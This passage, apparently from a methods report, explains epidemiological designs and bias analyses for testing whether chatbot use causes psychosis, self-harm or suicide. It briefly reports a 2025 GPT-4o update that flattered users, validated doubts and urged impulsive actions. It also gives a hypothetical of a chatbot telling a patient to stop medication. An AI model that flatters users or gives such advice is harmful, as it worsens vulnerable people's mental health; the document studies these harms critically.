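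A chatbot study could look for the same pattern. If psychotic symptoms were already more common in the weeks before people began using a chatbot intensively, that would suggest the illness had increased their use.

The same group studied suicide attempts in *Association of Risk of Suicide Attempts With Methylphenidate Treatment*. Among 25,629 patients, 154 had a first recorded attempt.

| Period | Rate ratio compared with untreated time |
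|---|---|
| 90 days before treatment | 6.55 (3.37 to 12.72) |
| First 90 days of treatment | 3.91 (1.62 to 9.42) |
| Later treatment | 1.35 (0.77 to 2.38) |

Anyone who ignored the period before treatment might have blamed the drug for a nearly fourfold increase. The rate ratio for the first 90 days of treatment compared with the previous 90 days was 0.78 (0.26 to 2.35). The researchers concluded that their results did not support a causal association. But the interval includes a doubling of risk. Crises also often subside on their own, so a ratio below 1 could still hide some harm if the risk would have fallen further without the drug.

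### Where these designs fail for chatbots

Both designs remove confounders that stay constant but not those that change over time, such as a breakup that leads someone to talk to a chatbot all night and also makes them suicidal. Researchers would have to record such events in both periods. The designs also don't show whether a chatbot worsened an illness or the illness increased chatbot use.

Psychosis also has no precise starting date. In the example of 100 events, suppose every diagnosis came three months after the illness began and researchers used the date of diagnosis. They would count events that began in the exposed weeks as unexposed, and the rate ratio would fall from 1.95 to about 0.93. Bots and colleagues advise against these designs for illnesses whose onset is hard to date. The designs are better suited to hospital-treated self-harm and suicide, for which records usually give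 at least the day.

The designs also miss harm that builds up slowly. Among the 64 accounts of harm analysed by Morrin and colleagues that gave a duration, people had used a chatbot for a median of 12 months. If six months of nightly conversations gradually made someone ill, their chatbot use in the week before the illness would look like their use in the week a month earlier. Someone who used a chatbot intensively throughout the study would have no unexposed time for comparison. A cohort or ordinary case-control study would suit such effects better.

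#### When the outcome changes later use

After a psychotic episode, a family might take away the person's phone. In a self-controlled case series, this would leave less exposed time after the episode and could make the chatbot look more harmful than it was. Death has a more extreme effect because it ends all later use.

Vaccine researchers have faced both problems. *A modified self‐controlled case series method for event‐dependent exposures* (Ghebremichael‐Weldeselassie, Jabagi and colleagues, 2022) studied Covid-19 vaccination in 2,894 French people who had had a brain haemorrhage. About a third died during the study, and many survivors delayed or cancelled their vaccination. With the standard method, the vaccine appeared to significantly raise or lower the risk, depending on how long a period before vaccination the researchers analysed separately.

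The modified method ignores any exposure after the event. It also treats each person as observed until the planned end of the study, even if the event killed them. But the length of each risk period must be known once it starts. Researchers could use the method to study the four weeks after a first intensive conversation, but not chatbot use that might continue indefinitely.

The standard method can work for deaths if researchers would know the exposure dates whether or not the person survived. In *Death following partner bereavement*, the exposure was the death of someone the person lived with, which researchers could observe even if the person had died first. The date a company changed a chatbot is also known whether or not a user survived. But if all users get the change on the same day, researchers cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that happened that day.

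A case-crossover study compares a person's chatbot use just before the event with their use in an earlier period, so it does not need data on later use. It would therefore be the simpler choice for studying suicide, provided researchers could obtain complete logs for both periods.

### Changes that users did not choose

When a company updates a chatbot, millions of people receive different replies without choosing to change how they use it. Parikh and colleagues suggest treating model updates, new safety filters and new laws as natural experiments, in which an outside event changes people's exposure. A particular user's developing illness could not have caused an update.

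The best-known example is OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it on 28 April. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On 29 April, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the reversal was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

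The update lasted about four days, so it can hardly explain by itself the cluster of harms that Morrin and colleagues found over the following months. A memory feature that carried information between chats came out in the same month, so researchers who compared March with May would measure the combined effect of both changes.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025, then restored access after users protested. It also reports that in late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026).

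In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations, and the ban took effect on 25 November, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). The study also notes that young people could easily sign up with a false age.

| Date | Change | Main difficulty for a study |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI released GPT-4o | The number of users was rising quickly |
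| 25 to 29 April 2025 | Sycophantic update and its reversal | It lasted only about four days |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default | OpenAI soon restored access for paying users |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat | Some could give a false age |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Few people still chose it |

Researchers could also study outages and national bans, such as Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023. That ban affected far fewer people than a similar one would today. Outages are sudden, but usually too short to show much. If 900 million users had an illustrative suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 person-years, about 51 would die by suicide in any five-hour period. Chance alone would often change that number by up to 14 in either direction, so only a large effect would be visible.

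### Interrupted time series

In an interrupted time series, researchers measure an outcome repeatedly before and after a change, and use the earlier trend to predict what would have happened without it. A simple model is

outcome in week t = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

where T is the week of the change and D is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The outcome starts at a and rises by b each week. The coefficient c measures any immediate jump, and d measures any change in the trend. The result is misleading if something else happened in the same week, or if the earlier trend would not have continued.

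Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, applied a more elaborate version to Reddit posts. They identified 30 occasions on which a company changed, restricted or withdrew an AI companion, including the April 2025 update, the withdrawal of GPT-4o and Character.AI's age restriction. For the 19 with a clear date and enough posts, they analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used three other Reddit communities, on films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, to account for wider trends.

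Software classified each post for signs of distress. Immediately after an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% (0.3% to 20.6%), and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5% (−1.2% to 25.3%). The immediate increase in suicidal expression was larger when the disruption removed something users relied on to maintain their relationship with the companion. Expressions of stress also rose at first, then eased.

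This is evidence that such changes upset online communities, but it does not show that anyone became ill. The increase may partly reflect distressed users posting more. The software may also misclassify grief over a lost companion as suicidal thinking. Do and colleagues generally included a change only if there was a documented negative reaction, unless users had lost access completely. They acknowledge that this may favour controversial changes. Selecting changes this way makes the study more likely to find an increase in distress.

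The study also shows why withdrawing a chatbot does not simply undo the effects of introducing it. Someone attached to GPT-4o might grieve for two weeks after losing it but be less likely to develop delusions over the next year. A 14-day study would record only the grief, so researchers would need to follow diagnoses and hospital visits for months to detect any longer-term benefit.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release, but such posts are not health outcomes. Most of the Vanderbilt cases also came after the release, though growth in use could explain their timing.

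As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used any of these changes to measure diagnosed psychosis, hospital-treated self-harm or suicide.

### Difference-in-differences

If a change affects only some people, researchers can use others as a comparison. A difference-in-differences study subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group. For Character.AI's restriction, researchers might compare self-harm among people just under and just over 18. Suppose hospitals treated the following numbers of cases per 100,000 people (illustrative):

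| Age | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 17 | 200 | 190 | −10 |
| 18 to 19 | 210 | 206 | −4 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −6 |

The estimate is six fewer cases per 100,000 among the younger group. It assumes that the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the restriction, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years, but they cannot rule out that something else, such as a school programme, affected only the younger group in 2025.

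Some teenagers kept using Character.AI after the restriction, and others may have moved to another chatbot. If only half stopped, the study would measure about half the effect of everyone stopping. It would still estimate the effect of the restriction as Character.AI enforced it, which is useful to lawmakers. The total effect could also combine harm and benefit. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), one young person said the app had helped them manage their mental health before the restriction took it away.

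In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so researchers could also compare paying users with free users. These groups differ in income and probably in how much they use ChatGPT, but that would not matter if their health had been following parallel trends. Researchers would need account data linked to health records to check those trends, because hospitals do not record who pays for ChatGPT.

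Researchers can also compare changes in people who start using a chatbot with changes in people who don't, but the evidence is weaker if the users chose when to start. An earlier study of Reddit users, described by Do and colleagues, made this comparison and found that several kinds of distressed expression increased among users of AI companions.

### Why population totals can miss an effect

If a change to a chatbot doubled the risk for 1% of people, the national total would rise by only 1%, as in the first section's example of intensive users. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by comparing two equal periods, researchers would need about 158,000 cases in the first period, even if nothing else changed. If there were 25 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 person-years, an illustrative rate, it would take more than six years for that many cases to occur in a country of 100 million.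 A change in how doctors record diagnoses could easily shift the recorded total by more than 1%.

The effect of GPT-4o's final withdrawal would be even harder to detect. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day. Even if the model had doubled those users' risk, removing it would reduce the total number of cases among all ChatGPT users by only about 0.1%.

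Researchers could detect the effect far more easily if they knew who was affected by the change. Among the one million affected people in that country, they would need about 24 cases before the change and 47 after it to detect a doubling of risk. At the illustrative incidence, that would take about five weeks on each side of the change.

The April update was too brief even for this. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 1% used ChatGPT intensively, they would have about 14 first episodes in four days at the usual rate, or 27 if the update doubled that rate. Researchers would have to find nearly all of these cases worldwide and date the start of each illness to within a few days.

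### Randomised rollouts

Companies could produce much stronger evidence by choosing at random which users receive an update first. Suppose one million intensive users in a country agreed to let researchers link their accounts to their health records. The company could give the update to a random half of them immediately and to the rest ten weeks later. If the update doubled the risk of psychosis from the illustrative rate, researchers would expect about 48 first episodes in the early group and 24 in the later group during those ten weeks.

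In a randomised rollout, users with and without the update would differ at the start only by chance, as in any randomised trial. News coverage, the season and other new features would affect both groups at the same time. This design therefore deals with two problems that other designs have. A self-controlled study cannot remove the effect of an illness that happens to worsen when use increases, and a simple comparison before and after an update cannot separate two changes made in the same week.

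Researchers should define intensive users by their use before the update, because the new version may change how long people talk. They should also compare everyone by the version the company assigned, even if some people switched to another chatbot. Otherwise, the comparison would leave out people who switched because they felt unwell.

Companies already run similar tests, though for other purposes. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI released the April 2025 update partly because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which give different users different versions. People may well prefer a chatbot that flatters them, so their ratings were a poor guide to safety. If OpenAI recorded who received each version, researchers could in principle link that data to health records, but the test may have been too small or too short to show an effect on a rare illness.

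A company should not release a version that it believes will make people ill, even to a randomly chosen group. If it considers an update safe and already plans to release it, a gradual rollout exposes fewer people to an unexpected harm than releasing it to everyone at once. An independent committee could monitor the health data and stop the rollout if one group did much worse. A safety improvement raises the opposite ethical problem, because half the users would have to wait for it. A short delay is easier to justify when there is real doubt about whether the change helps.

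A randomised rollout compares one version of a chatbot with another, so it would miss any harm that both versions cause equally. To detect such a harm, researchers would still need a cohort or case-control study that includes people who do not use chatbots.

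## Testing a result against bias and ruling out a link

In the earlier worked example of a case-control study, which uses illustrative numbers, 48 of 500 people with a first episode of psychosis and 50 of 1,000 controls used a chatbot heavily. Heavy users therefore had twice the odds of a first episode (odds ratio 2.0, 95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.0). The interval accounts only for chance. Confounding, misreported use or uneven participation could have produced the whole association or hidden a larger one. Researchers often cannot remove these biases, but they can use quantitative bias analysis to calculate how large the biases would have to be to change the conclusion.

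### The E-value

The simplest calculation concerns a confounder that nobody measured. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value. It is the smallest risk ratio that such a confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome, beyond everything the study adjusted for, to explain away a result completely:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 2.0 + √(2.0 × 1.0) = 3.41

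The odds ratio approximates the risk ratio because psychosis is rare. A confounder could therefore account for the whole finding if it were 3.41 times as common among heavy users as among other people and also multiplied the risk of psychosis by 3.41. If one figure were smaller, the other would have to be larger. For example, a confounder 2.5 times as common among heavy users would have to multiply the risk by six.

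VanderWeele and Ding recommend also reporting the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. For a lower limit of 1.3 it is 1.9, which means that much weaker confounding could make the result compatible with chance. In one of their examples, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as infants fed only breast milk. The E-value was 7.2 for this ratio and 3.0 for its lower limit. The study had not adjusted for smoking, but smoking would need very strong links with both formula feeding and death to explain a ratio that large.

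The E-value comes from a formula for the most that a confounder could inflate a risk ratio:

largest possible factor = (a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

Here a is how many times as common the confounder is among exposed people, and b is how many times it multiplies the risk. Most real confounders bias the result less than this. A confounder with a and b both equal to 3.41 would double the odds ratio only if every heavy user had it, along with 29% of other people. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) lists this 100% prevalence among the strong assumptions behind some E-value analyses. If 10% of heavy users and 2.9% of other people had the confounder, it would raise the odds ratio by 16%.

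Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, tested the E-value on Swedish records of 288,253 people with cancer. They treated 14 recorded confounders as the complete set, so the ratio after adjusting for all of them, 1.15, counted as the true effect of certain painkillers on later psychiatric diagnoses. Without adjustment the ratio was 1.24, which has an E-value of 1.79. The confounders' combined associations were far stronger, at 9.9 with painkiller use and 261 with psychiatric diagnosis, yet they had raised the ratio only from 1.15 to 1.24. Sjölander and Greenland conclude that a small E-value can make a sound result look fragile, while a large one can give false confidence because many modest confounders may together exceed it.

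Researchers also seem to interpret E-values to suit their conclusions. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) examined 87 papers that reported E-values, and only 14 of them concluded that confounding probably threatened a main finding. The median E-value was 1.88 where researchers thought confounding likely to affect the result and 1.82 where they thought it unlikely. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, which examines cannabis and birth defects, repeats a claim that E-values above 1.25 generally indicate a causal effect. An E-value of 1.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of only 1.04.

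VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, reply that the method has no such cut-off and that researchers should name the confounders they are worried about. They add that if three or four important known confounders are missing, researchers probably cannot answer the question with those data. A chatbot study without information on isolation, sleep, drug use and early symptoms would have this problem.

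### Testing a named confounder

Early symptoms are an obvious candidate, since people who are becoming ill may use chatbots more. If researchers can estimate how common a confounder is, they can calculate its effect directly:

bias factor = [1 + p₁(R − 1)] ÷ [1 + p₀(R − 1)]

where p₁ is the proportion of heavy users with early symptoms, p₀ is the proportion of other people with them, and R is the number of times the symptoms multiply the risk of psychosis. Suppose 40% of heavy users and 10% of others have early symptoms, which raise the risk fivefold (illustrative). The factor is

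[1 + 0.4 × 4] ÷ [1 + 0.1 × 4] = 2.6 ÷ 1.4 = 1.86

Dividing 2.0 by 1.86 gives an odds ratio of about 1.08, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.6, so early symptoms would account for nearly the whole association. This result depends heavily on the figures used, as the table shows for a study in which 10% of other people have early symptoms.

| Early symptoms multiply the risk by | 20% of heavy users have them | 40% have them | 60% have them |
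|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The same odds ratio of 2.0 could therefore reflect a large harm, no effect or even protection. Buck and Maheux's survey of young Americans, described earlier, gives a rough idea of how common psychosis risk is among frequent users and others. Among people who had used generative AI, 22.0% of those with elevated scores for psychosis risk used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the rest. If a quarter of all these users had elevated scores, the share would be about 43% among frequent users and 22% among the others. If people with elevated scores had five times the risk of the outcome, the bias factor would be 1.4, and adjusting for it would lower the odds ratio from 2.0 to 1.4.

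The fivefold figure is still a guess, and a questionnaire score is a much milder sign than the early symptoms a psychiatrist would recognise. If chatbots caused some of the symptoms, this correction would also remove part of the real effect.

### Correcting for misreported use and uneven participation

If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity of reported use, they can work backwards from what people reported to what they did:

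true exposure = (observed exposure − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, 9.6% of cases and 5.0% of controls reported heavy use. The corrected odds ratio depends on the errors in each group (illustrative figures):

| Errors in reported use | Corrected odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80% and specificity 98% in both groups | 2.7 |
| Sensitivity 90% in cases and 70% in controls, specificity 98% in both | 2.0 |
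| As in the row above, but specificity 96% in cases | 1.5 |

The data rule out some assumptions, such as a specificity of 94%. At that specificity, about 6% of controls would falsely report heavy use, but only 5.0% reported it at all.

To correct for selection, researchers divide the odds ratio by the selection factor from the section on choosing controls. If 40% of heavy users and 50% of other people agreed to be controls, and participation among cases did not depend on chatbot use, the factor would be 1.25 and an odds ratio of 2.0 would fall to 1.6.

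When a study has several biases, the order of correction matters. *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash, Fox and colleagues, 2014) advises correcting them in the reverse of the order in which they arose. Confounding usually arises first, in the population, followed by selection bias during recruitment and then measurement error. Correcting errors in the reports therefore comes first, and raises the estimate from 2.0 to 2.7 under the first row of the table. Dividing by 1.25 for selection gives 2.2, and dividing by 1.86 for confounding by early symptoms leaves 1.16.

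Correcting for only one bias can barely improve an estimate, or make it much worse. In *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 studies of breastfeeding and asthma with several biases and a true risk ratio of 0.51. The uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.73. Correcting one bias at a time never brought the average below 0.71, and in one case pushed it above 10. Correcting all of them together gave 0.50. But the researchers had set the size of each bias themselves, and nobody would know those sizes in a real study.

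### Probabilistic bias analysis

A single corrected figure such as 1.16 looks more certain than it is. In probabilistic bias analysis, researchers replace each assumed value with a range of plausible ones and follow four steps:

1. Choose a distribution for each bias, stating how likely different values are.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution and correct the result.
3. Add random variation to allow for chance.
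4. Repeat this many thousands of times, then report the median and the range that contains 95% of the corrected results.

For the study of heavy use, researchers might choose these illustrative distributions, which are on a logarithmic scale. Each factor is the number by which the bias multiplies the true odds ratio.

| Bias | Median factor | 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Early symptoms | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
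| Selection | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.35 |
| Errors in reported use | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

The corrected odds ratios would have a median of 1.6, and 95% of them would lie between 0.85 and 3.1. About 7% would be below 1. This wider interval includes 1, so it does not rule out no effect, as the original interval of 1.3 to 3.0 had seemed to. Harm is still more likely than not if the distributions are right.

A different choice of distributions could change that conclusion. If the median factor for early symptoms were 1.86 instead of 1.4, the median corrected odds ratio would be 1.2, and 27% of the results would be below 1. A company and a claimant's expert could therefore both run competent analyses and reach opposite conclusions. Researchers should publish their distributions, the evidence for them and their code, and they should preferably fix their plan before they see the results.

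Evidence about bias has to come from outside the main data, because a study's odds ratio looks the same whether bias or a real effect produced it. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* describes validation studies as the usual source. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes*, for example, compared people's descriptions of their diet with records of what they ate over 24 hours. Researchers could similarly check reported chatbot use against conversation logs from a subsample. For confounding, *Quantitative bias analysis in practice* describes using measured factors as benchmarks for unmeasured ones. If measured isolation had a bias factor of 1.3, researchers would need a good reason to assume a much larger one for an unmeasured factor.

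*Risk of Stroke Hospitalization After Infertility Treatment* shows how easily the choice of assumptions can go wrong. It ran 500,000 simulations to allow for three biases, but that number of repetitions does not make up for poor assumptions. It drew sensitivity from a range of 0.4 to 0.8, although it cites a validation study in which hospital databases had a sensitivity of 0.03 for infertility treatment. It also gave the unmeasured confounder the same range of prevalence in treated and untreated women, so adjusting for confounding could widen the spread of results but hardly move its centre.

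Lash and colleagues add that when cases and controls answer the same questions, their errors are likely to be similar, so drawing the two groups' sensitivities independently would produce many implausible combinations.

### What it means to rule out a link

Suppose the study had instead found heavy use in 5% of both cases and controls. The odds ratio would be 1.0, but with 500 cases and 1,000 controls, the confidence interval would run from 0.6 to 1.6. This result would not justify a headline that chatbots do not cause psychosis, because it would also be compatible with a 60% increase in risk. A result that is not statistically significant shows only that the study could not distinguish the effect from zero, which may be because the study was too small.

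A study can't show that a risk is exactly zero, but it can rule out an increase above a certain size if the upper confidence limit, after allowance for bias, is below that size. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance on the smallest harm worth detecting, and the relative increase in risk is a poor guide on its own. The first section estimated that 225,000 of 900 million users would have a first episode each year by coincidence. A 20% increase shared by all users would add 45,000 cases a year, twenty times the 2,250 added by a doubling of risk confined to nine million heavy users.

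Small increases are much harder to rule out. If chatbots had no effect, a study with one control per case would need the following numbers of cases for an 80% chance that its upper limit fell below a given odds ratio:

| Upper limit below | 5% of controls exposed | 60% of controls exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 690 | 140 |
| 1.5 | 2,010 | 400 |
| 1.2 | 9,930 | 1,970 |

An unbiased study of any chatbot use, with about 60% of people exposed, could rule out a 20% increase in risk with roughly 2,000 cases. But a modest bias could hide an increase that small. VanderWeele and Ding show that the E-value formula also applies to confounding that hides a real effect. An unmeasured confounder could make a true risk ratio of 1.2 appear as 1.0 if its associations with chatbot use and psychosis were each only 1.69. It would have to bias the result in the opposite direction from early symptoms, as could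 happen if people with good jobs and many friends used chatbots more and had a lower risk of psychosis.

#### False reassurance from poor measurement

Errors in reported use are even more likely to give false reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that heavy use doubles the odds of psychosis and 5% of controls are heavy users. Suppose also that the questionnaire identifies only 40% of heavy users in each group and wrongly counts 10% of other people as heavy users. A study of 2,000 cases and 2,000 controls would then find heavy use in 12.9% of cases and 11.5% of controls, an odds ratio of 1.14 with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.37.

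This result is not significant, and the upper limit of its confidence interval appears to rule out a 40% increase, although the true increase is 100%. If researchers knew the error rates, they could recover the true odds ratio of 2.0, but the corrected interval would run from about 0.6 to 6 because most people recorded as heavy users were not heavy users.

Lash and colleagues make the same point about vaccines and autism. Researchers who find no association and want to conclude that none exists must examine misclassification, since it usually pulls results towards 1, the value that indicates no association. Anyone who cites a study to reassure the public about chatbots should have to show how accurately it measured chatbot use.

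### From a population to one person

If the odds ratio of 2.0 survived all these tests, researchers could estimate how many illnesses heavy use had caused. Among exposed people with the illness, the attributable fraction is

(RR − 1) ÷ RR

With a risk ratio of 2, half of the heavy users who became ill would have stayed well during the study without heavy use. The fraction is 17% for a ratio of 1.2, 33% for 1.5 and 67% for 3. In the example, 9.6% of the cases were heavy users, so with a ratio of 2, heavy use would account for about 4.8% of all first episodes.

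*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a guide for American judges, distinguishes general causation, whether something can cause an illness, from specific causation, whether it did so in a particular person. Epidemiology addresses general causation, but a court has to decide specific causation, even when the science is unsettled. In an American injury case, the claimant usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm.

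Some courts use the attributable fraction to connect evidence about a group to the cause of one person's illness. If the risk ratio is above 2, the fraction is above 50%, so the exposure more likely than not caused the illness of a randomly chosen exposed patient. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, lists American decisions on this rule. In *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), a federal court in New York stated that epidemiological evidence is sufficient only if the ratio is greater than 2. In *Norris v. Baxter Healthcare* (2005), an appeals court discussed this requirement but did not decide whether to impose it, because the claimant had not reliably shown general causation.

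One objection is that a risk ratio is an average. In an earlier example, only one heavy user in five had a kind of conversation that tripled the risk, so the ratio for all heavy users was 1.4. The attributable fraction would be 29%, so every claim would fail under the rule. But the fraction would be 67% for someone whose log contained that kind of conversation, and zero for the other heavy users. If the average were higher, some of those other users could win without good reason.

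Another objection is that the doubling rule does not work when exposure brings on earlier an illness that would have happened anyway. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) attributes this objection to the judges' guide and replies that researchers can calculate the risk ratio separately for different periods after exposure begins.

That reply does not fully solve the problem. Suppose 100 people would fall ill each year, and a chatbot brings every illness forward by up to six months. Everyone due to fall ill in the first 18 months would do so in the first year, so that year would have 150 cases instead of 100. Each later year would still have 100. The risk ratio would be 1.5 in the first year and 1.0 afterwards, never exceeding 2, even though the chatbot had hastened every illness. The attributable fraction is based on the extra cases within a period, which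 can be fewer than the people the exposure affected.

The rule also assumes that the ratio is unbiased. A ratio of 2.3 would satisfy it, but correcting for confounding by a factor of only 1.2 would reduce the ratio to 1.9. For these reasons, a ratio above 2 is neither necessary nor sufficient to show what caused one person's harm. Other evidence can matter more. If a log shows that a chatbot told a patient to stop taking medication, and the patient did so and relapsed two weeks later, that sequence is relevant whatever the average ratio is for heavy users.

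### Combining studies with different biases

In *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, Pearce (2023) argues that researchers usually establish causes by combining evidence from varied designs and populations, rather than from one ideal study. Repeating the same design is less useful. If three chatbot studies each found an odds ratio of 2.0 with an interval from 1.3 to 3.0, pooling them would narrow the interval to about 1.6 to 2.5. If early symptoms had inflated all three odds ratios, the pooled estimate would be just as biased but look more certain.

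This happened with power lines and childhood leukaemia. Lash and colleagues describe more than a dozen studies of electromagnetic fields in homes, with risk ratios around 1.7. Pooling them gave an interval from 1.3 to 2.3, and some groups called for costly measures such as moving power lines. A probabilistic bias analysis then produced much wider intervals that easily included no effect. One remedy is to adjust each study for its own biases before pooling, as *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* sets out. This method relies partly on assessors' judgments because evidence about the size of those biases is often missing.

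Agreement between studies is more informative when their biases run in opposite directions. A study that depends on bereaved families' memories may exaggerate harm, while a company study that leaves out closed accounts may understate it. If both produced a ratio near 2, neither bias could explain the agreement. Early symptoms could still have inflated both ratios, so researchers would also want a randomised rollout or a negative control of the kind described earlier.

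Antidepressants are a precedent because people often start taking them when they are most distressed, which may also be when they turn to a chatbot. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analysed 24 placebo-controlled trials in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those who took an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those who took a placebo, and nobody died by suicide. Random assignment prevented confounding by distress, but the trials lasted only weeks or months and were far too small to measure an effect on deaths.

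Observational studies covered many more people but had other biases. Gregory Simon and colleagues (2006) found in American health-plan records that suicide attempts were most common in the month before antidepressant treatment and declined after treatment began. As with methylphenidate, crises that subsided on their own could produce this pattern even if the drugs did some harm. Robert Gibbons and colleagues (2006) found lower suicide rates among children and young adolescents in American counties where doctors prescribed more of the newer antidepressants, but those counties may also have had better mental health care.

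The findings were less contradictory than they seemed, because they concerned different outcomes and periods. A drug could increase suicidal thoughts in some young people during the first weeks and still prevent deaths by treating depression over the following year. The FDA ordered a prominent warning in 2004 and extended it to young adults in 2007. Researchers were still disputing how the drugs affected deaths and whether the warning discouraged useful treatment. Regulators could face a similar decision about chatbots if a randomised rollout showed an increase in suicidal thoughts long before any study was large enough to measure suicides.
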